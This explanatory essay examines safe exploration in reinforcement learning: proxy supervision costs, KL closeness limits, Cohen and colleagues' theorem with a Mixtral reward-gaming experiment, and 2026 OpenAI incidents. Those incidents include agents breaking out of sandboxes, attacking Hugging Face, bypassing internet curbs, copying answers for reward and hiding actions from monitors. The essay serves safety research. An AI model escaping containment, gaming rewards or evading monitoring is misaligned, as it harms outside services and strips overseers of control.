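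Other measurements confirm that teleoperation is slow. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds of human time per demonstration, or two hours for 150. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and produced 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, compared with 45 minutes for one person filming their own hands. The assumed wage also matters a great deal. *SUN* (2026) assumes a wage of only $7.25 an hour for human teleoperation and still finds that training a program to do the job becomes cheaper after 16 to 57 demonstrations.

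Developers now want very large amounts of this data. The company Generalist AI says in *GEN-1* that it trained its robot model on half a million hours of real-world data, up from 270,000 hours for its earlier GEN-0 model. At the Chinese price, half a million hours of teleoperation would cost about $58 million.

Recordings of people using computers need no robot, but their cost varies even more. *OpenCUA* (2025) collected 22,000 demonstrations in six months from part-time workers, who completed about ten an hour. The work cost about $20,000, or roughly $0.90 per task. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) needed far more labour for 850 long recordings, which it used to test whether AI models can tell if a computer task was done correctly.

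| Stage | Hours per recording | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and recording the tasks | 4.00 | 3,400 |
| First review | 1.70 | 1,445 |
| Classifying the mistakes | 0.25 | 212.5 |
| Second review | 1.20 | 1,020 |
| Total | 7.15 | 6,077.5 |

The recordings total 166 hours, and each hour took about 37 hours of work. Extra rounds of review brought the total work to three times the original estimate of 1,960 hours. The tasks partly explain the difference from *OpenCUA*, since they had a median length of 121 steps and came in carefully matched pairs. But checking took 44% of the time, and a safety record would need checking too, because a learner could infer from a mislabelled catastrophe that the action is safe.

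These prices are for recording people succeeding at ordinary tasks, which they can do on demand. None of them covers examples of danger. Nobody can collect large numbers of near-accidents on demand unless they stage them.

### Slower learners and missed discoveries

A learner can also inherit the limitations of the agents that act for it. *RoboPaint* (2026) found that operators took 2.6 to 5.3 times as long to do a task through a robot as people took by hand, with the widest gaps in complex tasks such as folding clothes. A learner that imitates the operators will work at roughly their pace, even if the robot could safely go faster.

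The learner also picks up clumsy movements. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, draws on more than 200,000 hours of data collection and found that policies trained on demonstrations with detours reproduce about 90% of the extra distance. If an operator's hand travels 20 cm farther than it needs to, the trained robot will travel about 18 cm farther than it needs to.

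Proxies also tend to work in familiar conditions. Zhang and colleagues recorded all their teleoperated data in one scene. Robots trained on these data succeeded in 84 of 100 trials in that scene, but in only 46 when the researchers added an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured lights. Robots trained on the generated data, which included varied surfaces and lighting, succeeded in 93 trials in the original scene and 87 in the altered one.

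Discoveries are harder to value because nobody knows in advance how useful they will be. Suppose a warehouse has a shortcut that looks unsafe but is safe and saves 10 seconds a trip. A learner exploring for itself might try it within 10 trips. If its proxies take the shortcut only once in 1,000 trips, the learner discovers it about 990 trips later, and the delay adds 2.75 hours of driving, which is a small loss compared with a crash. But if the proxies never take the shortcut, a learner that depends entirely on them loses 10 seconds on every trip, or about 2,800 hours over a million trips. In medicine or engineering, the missed discovery could be worth much more than the supervision.

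### When are the proxies worth their cost?

Let a be the number of accidents that the proxies prevent, after subtracting any they cause themselves, and let L be the average cost of an accident. The people involved work H hours at a wage of w, and K covers all other costs, including slower learning and missed discoveries. The arrangement pays for itself if

a · L > w · H + K

The break-even price of an accident is therefore (w · H + K) / a. In the HACO experiment, supervision prevented about 2,700 collisions in training. At $40 an hour, the 50 minutes of supervision would cost about $33. If we ignore K, supervision was worthwhile if a collision cost more than 1.2 cents. The collisions were simulated and cost nothing, but a real one would cost far more than 1.2 cents.

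Preventing each accident costs far more when accidents are rare. Suppose the blocker that took $11 million of watching to train then supervises the learner for 10 billion steps and stops 99% of catastrophic attempts. It prevents about 9,900 accidents, so the watching breaks even if each accident would have cost about $1,100. If catastrophic attempts are ten times rarer, the watching costs $111 million, the blocker prevents only 990 accidents, and the break-even figure rises a hundredfold, to about $112,000 per accident. Training a blocker on observed attempts therefore best suits frequent, moderate accidents, and becomes very expensive for the rare disasters that people most want to prevent.

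The formula also requires a reliable estimate of a. If a disaster would cost $1 billion and its probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand, preventing it is worth between $1,000 and $1 million. Observing a few thousand safe steps can't narrow that range.

The formula is useless when people cannot agree on L. Some would put a price on a death or the loss of a species, and others would refuse. Treating a catastrophe as never acceptable, as Saunders and colleagues do, in effect makes L infinite. Any reduction in risk then justifies any expense, so the formula cannot help anyone choose between two precautions, and it would always favour not running the learner at all.

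Developers can avoid putting a price on such a loss by setting a maximum acceptable risk and looking for the cheapest arrangement that stays within it. Someone still has to choose the maximum, and the people exposed to the risk may want a lower one than the developers who pay for the supervision.

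## What can still go wrong?

Proxies make mistakes too, and a learner that is only as safe as its proxies inherits their risk. Suppose a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, independently of the other steps. Over a million steps, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Many of the guarantees for learners that ask for help compare the learner with its mentor. Here the mentor has a 37% chance of surviving all one million steps. A learner whose survival chance is within two percentage points of the mentor's would have very low regret but would probably still cause a catastrophe. To keep the risk over a million steps below 1%, the mentor's risk must be no more than about one in 100 million per step.

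The learner may also act far more often than any mentor. A person who makes a decision every 10 seconds for 2,000 hours a year makes 720,000 decisions. If one decision in 100 million causes a catastrophe, that person has a 0.7% chance of causing one in a year. A thousand copies of an equally careful learner, working the same hours, would make 720 million decisions and almost certainly cause at least one.

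A short record without accidents cannot show that a mentor's risk is that low, and the same is true for a language model. Adding a second proxy to check the first helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

A learner can be safer than its mentor. If a driver presses the wrong pedal once in 1,000 stops, a learner that always does what the driver usually does will not make that mistake. But it will copy a mistake the driver makes every time, such as driving onto a bridge that is too weak for the car.

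### The learner's own situations

After the hand-over, the learner's own choices determine which situations it meets. Suppose it copies a driver correctly on 99% of steps in situations the driver's record covers, but cannot recover from a mistake. On 100-step trips, it will go astray 63% of the time and spend an average of 37 steps per trip lost. If it could recover from each mistake at once, it would average one bad step per trip.

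A further difficulty is that a learner has to depart from what its proxies did in order to do better than them. Sometimes it only needs to choose a familiar action more often, like Cohen and Hutter's learner whose mentor tossed a coin between a good action and a better one. But it can also combine familiar actions in a way its proxies rarely or never did. Suppose a delivery route has five steep shortcuts, and human drivers take each one on a tenth of their trips, independently. They take all five on only one trip in 100,000, so a record of 10,000 trips has less than a 10% chance of including such a trip. A learner trained to save time may start taking all five on every trip, and only then learn that together they drain the battery.

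Rare dangers may also be missing from the record. If a child runs into the road on one trip in 10,000, a record of 5,000 trips has a 61% chance of containing no such case. Careful proxies can make the record even less informative. A driver who always slows down near schools may never have a near miss there, so the record contains no evidence that slowing down is useful, and a learner trained to save time would count it as wasted time. A pessimistic learner would keep slowing down because it has no examples of driving fast near a school, but it would also keep every useless habit of the driver's for the same reason.

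People can supply some of the missing evidence by judging imagined cases. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) introduced this approach, which Rahtz and colleagues later used in their apple-collecting arena. The approach works only for dangers that the learner's model can generate.

### A reward that measures the wrong thing

Safe exploration prevents harm while the learner finds out what its actions do, but a learner that already knows exactly what they do can still cause harm if its reward is badly chosen. Suppose a robot must divide its battery life between cleaning floors and checking fire doors. If the reward counts only clean floors, the policy that earns the most reward never checks a door.

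*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes real cases of learners that earned reward with unintended results. A simulated humanoid rewarded for walking developed a bizarre way of moving. Other learners exploited errors in a simulator and would have achieved little in reality. Programs that chose social media links to maximise clicks succeeded, but also affected people in ways their designers had not intended. A sufficiently capable learner would probably recognise that it could get more reward by taking control of the process that determines its reward and stopping people from interfering.

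A contributor to the online discussion *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level* relates this to how much guidance the training gives. A simulated walker rewarded only for reaching a distant point may succeed by exploiting the simulator's physics to launch itself across the world. Training on recorded movements is easier and leaves far fewer possible solutions, which look more like walking.

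### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers therefore often let a learner seek reward only while its policy stays close to one they trust. The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a))

The sum runs over all actions a, π is the learner's new policy, and β is the trusted one. The result, in units called nats, is zero if the two policies are identical. It rises steeply when the learner often takes actions the trusted policy rarely takes. For example, suppose the learner takes a certain action half the time and otherwise behaves like the trusted policy.

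| How often the trusted policy takes the action | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.5 nats |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 2.8 nats |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 6.2 nats |
| Never | Infinite |

A learner with any finite limit on its divergence can therefore never do something that the trusted policy would never do. Some other measures don't guarantee this. For example, a limit on the total difference between the two sets of probabilities might let the learner take an action 5% of the time that the trusted policy would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit of that kind, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely. If maximising the reward is dangerous, the learner is then more likely to act dangerously than the trusted policy, even when the trusted policy is perfect.

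*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) applies the same idea to robots, limiting how far the robot's policy can diverge from a human's in each state separately. A limit on the average across states would be weaker, since a divergence of 5 nats in one state out of 1,000 adds only 0.005 nats to the average. If the human's and the robot's movements both vary around their averages with the same spread σ, a limit of ε nats keeps those averages within σ · √(2ε) of each other. With ε = 0.5 and a spread of 1 cm, the robot's average movement can differ from the human's by at most 1 cm.

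*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) warns that adding a penalty to the objective for straying from a trusted policy gives only limited safety during training, because the penalty shapes the learner's preferences but does not block any action. A strict limit on straying can also keep the learner from improving on a mediocre policy, so some researchers relax the limit as training proceeds. The paper instead recommends letting the trusted policy directly influence the learner's actions during exploration, as a supervisor would.

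### Why closeness to an imitation can fail

Designers rarely have the trusted policy itself, so they use a program trained on a record of what trusted people did to predict what those people would do. Cohen and colleagues argue that keeping the learner's behavior close to this program's predictions may not keep it close to what the people would actually do.

Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the program gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because the record is too short to rule it out. This is an excellent prediction by the usual standard, with an error of only 0.001 nats. But a learner that takes the action half the time has a divergence of only 2.8 nats from the program and an infinite divergence from the people.

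The problem is worse in new situations. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as a description of the people it imitates, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then acts to maximise the reward. The event could be the first email the learner sends to the White House. A record in which nobody seized control would rule out programs that predict a seizure of control from the start, but it can't rule out programs that switch later, because they make exactly the same predictions as the originals until the event happens.

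If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the programs that switch have about a millionth of the originals' weight. Once the event has happened, the learner can follow the reward-maximising policy with a total KL divergence of about ln(1,000,000), or 14 nats, however long it continues. Over a million actions, this averages 0.000014 nats per action, so a limit that seems strict per action can allow a complete change of behaviour.

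Cohen and Hutter used nearly the same construction in 2020 to make a learner safer. Their pessimistic learner held back because one of its models predicted disaster after any unprecedented event. In this theorem, the learner is instead free to act because of a possibility that the data cannot exclude.

A longer record helps very little. As it grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

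The researchers tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and they trained a second copy to play the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowance at the start to establish the silence and needed almost none to maintain it. It also switched to narrower line spacing to fit more rewards into each conversation. An allowance of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing, and it stayed silent only some of the time. Longer conversations with the same total allowance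 did not make the silence rarer, and with 20 nats they made it more common.

A policy that does something in every conversation can be within 10 nats of the original only if the original does it in at least one conversation in about 22,000 (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was closer to Mixtral than to the people Mixtral imitates. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

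The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The theorem would require silence to be simple because it maximised the reward, but it was simple for another reason. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because its teacher had learned too little. The proof also assumes an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and it predicts danger only where near-maximum reward is dangerous and the learner is capable enough to find out how to get it.

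### Proposed repairs

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary predictor with the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2021. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If two models give an action a probability of one in 1,000 and a third gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero, and the learner cannot take it under any finite allowance. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, a learner that stays within 10 nats of the imitator also stays within 10 nats of the demonstrator.

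The learner has to ask for help when the models disagree too much to allow any action. The proof guarantees that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so it could still ask with probability t^(−0.4) at step t, or about 6,600 times in the first million steps. Nobody knows how to run such an imitator efficiently. Several ordinary models could replace the full set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same danger. Cohen and colleagues also expect any closeness limit to hold back the most capable systems, and hope only for "decently-superhuman performance".

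In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader proposed measuring closeness at several scales, because each word of a strange conversation may look normal given the words before it even when a summary of the whole looks odd. The reader said this would need testing, since a strange conversation could also have an ordinary summary.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead rely on the learner's aversion to large losses. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner believes that a large negative reward, −L, is also possible. After a long period of high rewards, it becomes reluctant to try new schemes. If its familiar policy is worth 0.9 and a new scheme would give either 1 or −99, the scheme is worthwhile only if the chance of the bad result is below 0.1%. A learner that is doing badly has less reason to be careful. If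 its familiar policy were worth only 0.1, it would accept a risk of up to 0.9%.

### Language models learn from people, then from their own trials

Developers train today's language-model agents in a way that resembles a hand-over. The model first learns to predict text written by people, who unknowingly acted as its proxies by having the arguments, writing the programs and making the mistakes it learns from. Developers often add demonstrations of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a closeness limit at this stage, with the original text predictor as the trusted policy.

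In the last stage, the learner explores for itself again. When the model only writes answers, a failed attempt is usually just bad text. But an agent that can run programs and use online tools explores by acting on computer systems, some of which may belong to other people.

At this stage, developers mostly rely on containment, the laboratory approach to safe exploration. Unlike Hibbard's learner, which never acts, the agent acts in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, while developers monitor it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as people intend).

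### What went wrong in 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, the agents were not supposed to have internet access or communicate with each other, but they found ways to do both. One of these models later drove an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

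The training may have encouraged this behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one run increasingly probed their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards after doing so. One agent, told to recreate a program, gained access to the original, copied the answer, and received a reward for success.

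The Hugging Face attack happened in July during an evaluation, not a training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and added new protections.

Models also caused problems in other settings that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when employees used it. Earlier tests had not revealed these failures. OpenAI also reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model took two unauthorised actions while trying to complete its task in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody had given the agents explicit rules for using the internet, which the institute considers a possible cause.

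The next serious training incident occurred on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on it. An agent had to identify the author of a blog post using a search tool and a stored copy of the web, and had no permission to use the live internet. When the tool returned irrelevant results, the agent got around the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

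The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued. A human reviewer acknowledged an alert, and about two and a half hours later someone stopped the run by hand. OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training this one. Its protections had depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI had made after the July attack were not enough.

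OpenAI said the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". A penalty arrives only after the agent has acted, so it can make later attempts rarer but can't undo the first. In the Atari experiments, the learner that received penalties without a blocker never completely stopped causing catastrophes.

### Safety cases, and the months that followed

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people have long used safety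 cases. OpenAI treats them as a goal to work towards, and admits that developers will find it hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家) summarises OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for training frontier AI. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also track where they had used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade other models, so that they could remove its effects. This last measure addresses the concern that one model's traits may pass to another through data that looks harmless.

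This kind of automatic pause would not have been enough in September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert but the run continued. Somebody also has to decide quickly what to do next.

Before resuming training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, escaped, and communicated when they should have been isolated, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a difficult route.

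Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified this.

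By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. It also agreed to let four outside organisations study its systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

Critics wanted more fundamental changes. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over". He was criticising the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the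 company over what his office calls at least 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge.

OpenAI's chief executive and president have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that the proposal does not specify who would enforce this. For the first such level, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI has found that this monitoring becomes harder as models improve.

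### Could proxies have prevented these incidents?

| Incident | Setting | What proxies could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Agents communicated and reached the internet, May and June | Training | Taken the actions themselves, or blocked the agents' attempts |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | Blocked actions outside the test, but not taken the model's place |
| Failures of a long-running model, reported in July | Use by employees | Supervised the model while it worked |
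| Unauthorised actions in a UK evaluation | Evaluation | Blocked actions outside the test, but not taken the model's place |
| Agent contacted an outside chatbot, September | Training | Taken over when the search tool failed, or blocked the attempt |

Proxies could have helped most during training. A person whose search tool had broken would probably have reported the fault, and the model could have learned to do the same. A mentor who acts only when asked might not have helped, because the model would have had to treat the broken tool as a reason to ask for help.

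In September, a reviewer saw the alert only after the agent had acted. To stop it, a supervisor would have had to approve actions before they took effect. If 1,000 agents each act every 10 seconds and a person needs 5 seconds to judge an action, approving every action would take 500 people working at the same time. Checking only attempts to reach outside systems would take far fewer people. If the agents never need outside access, a fixed rule that blocks it is simpler still, provided it works. OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking after the September incident and said that either would have prevented it.

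People cannot act in the model's place during an evaluation, because the test is meant to show what the model does by itself, though they can stop it from affecting anyone outside the test. Better training might also have made the July attack less likely, since some agents had already been rewarded for similar behaviour. But a model that had learned only from what people have written could still attempt a break-in, because people have described many of them.
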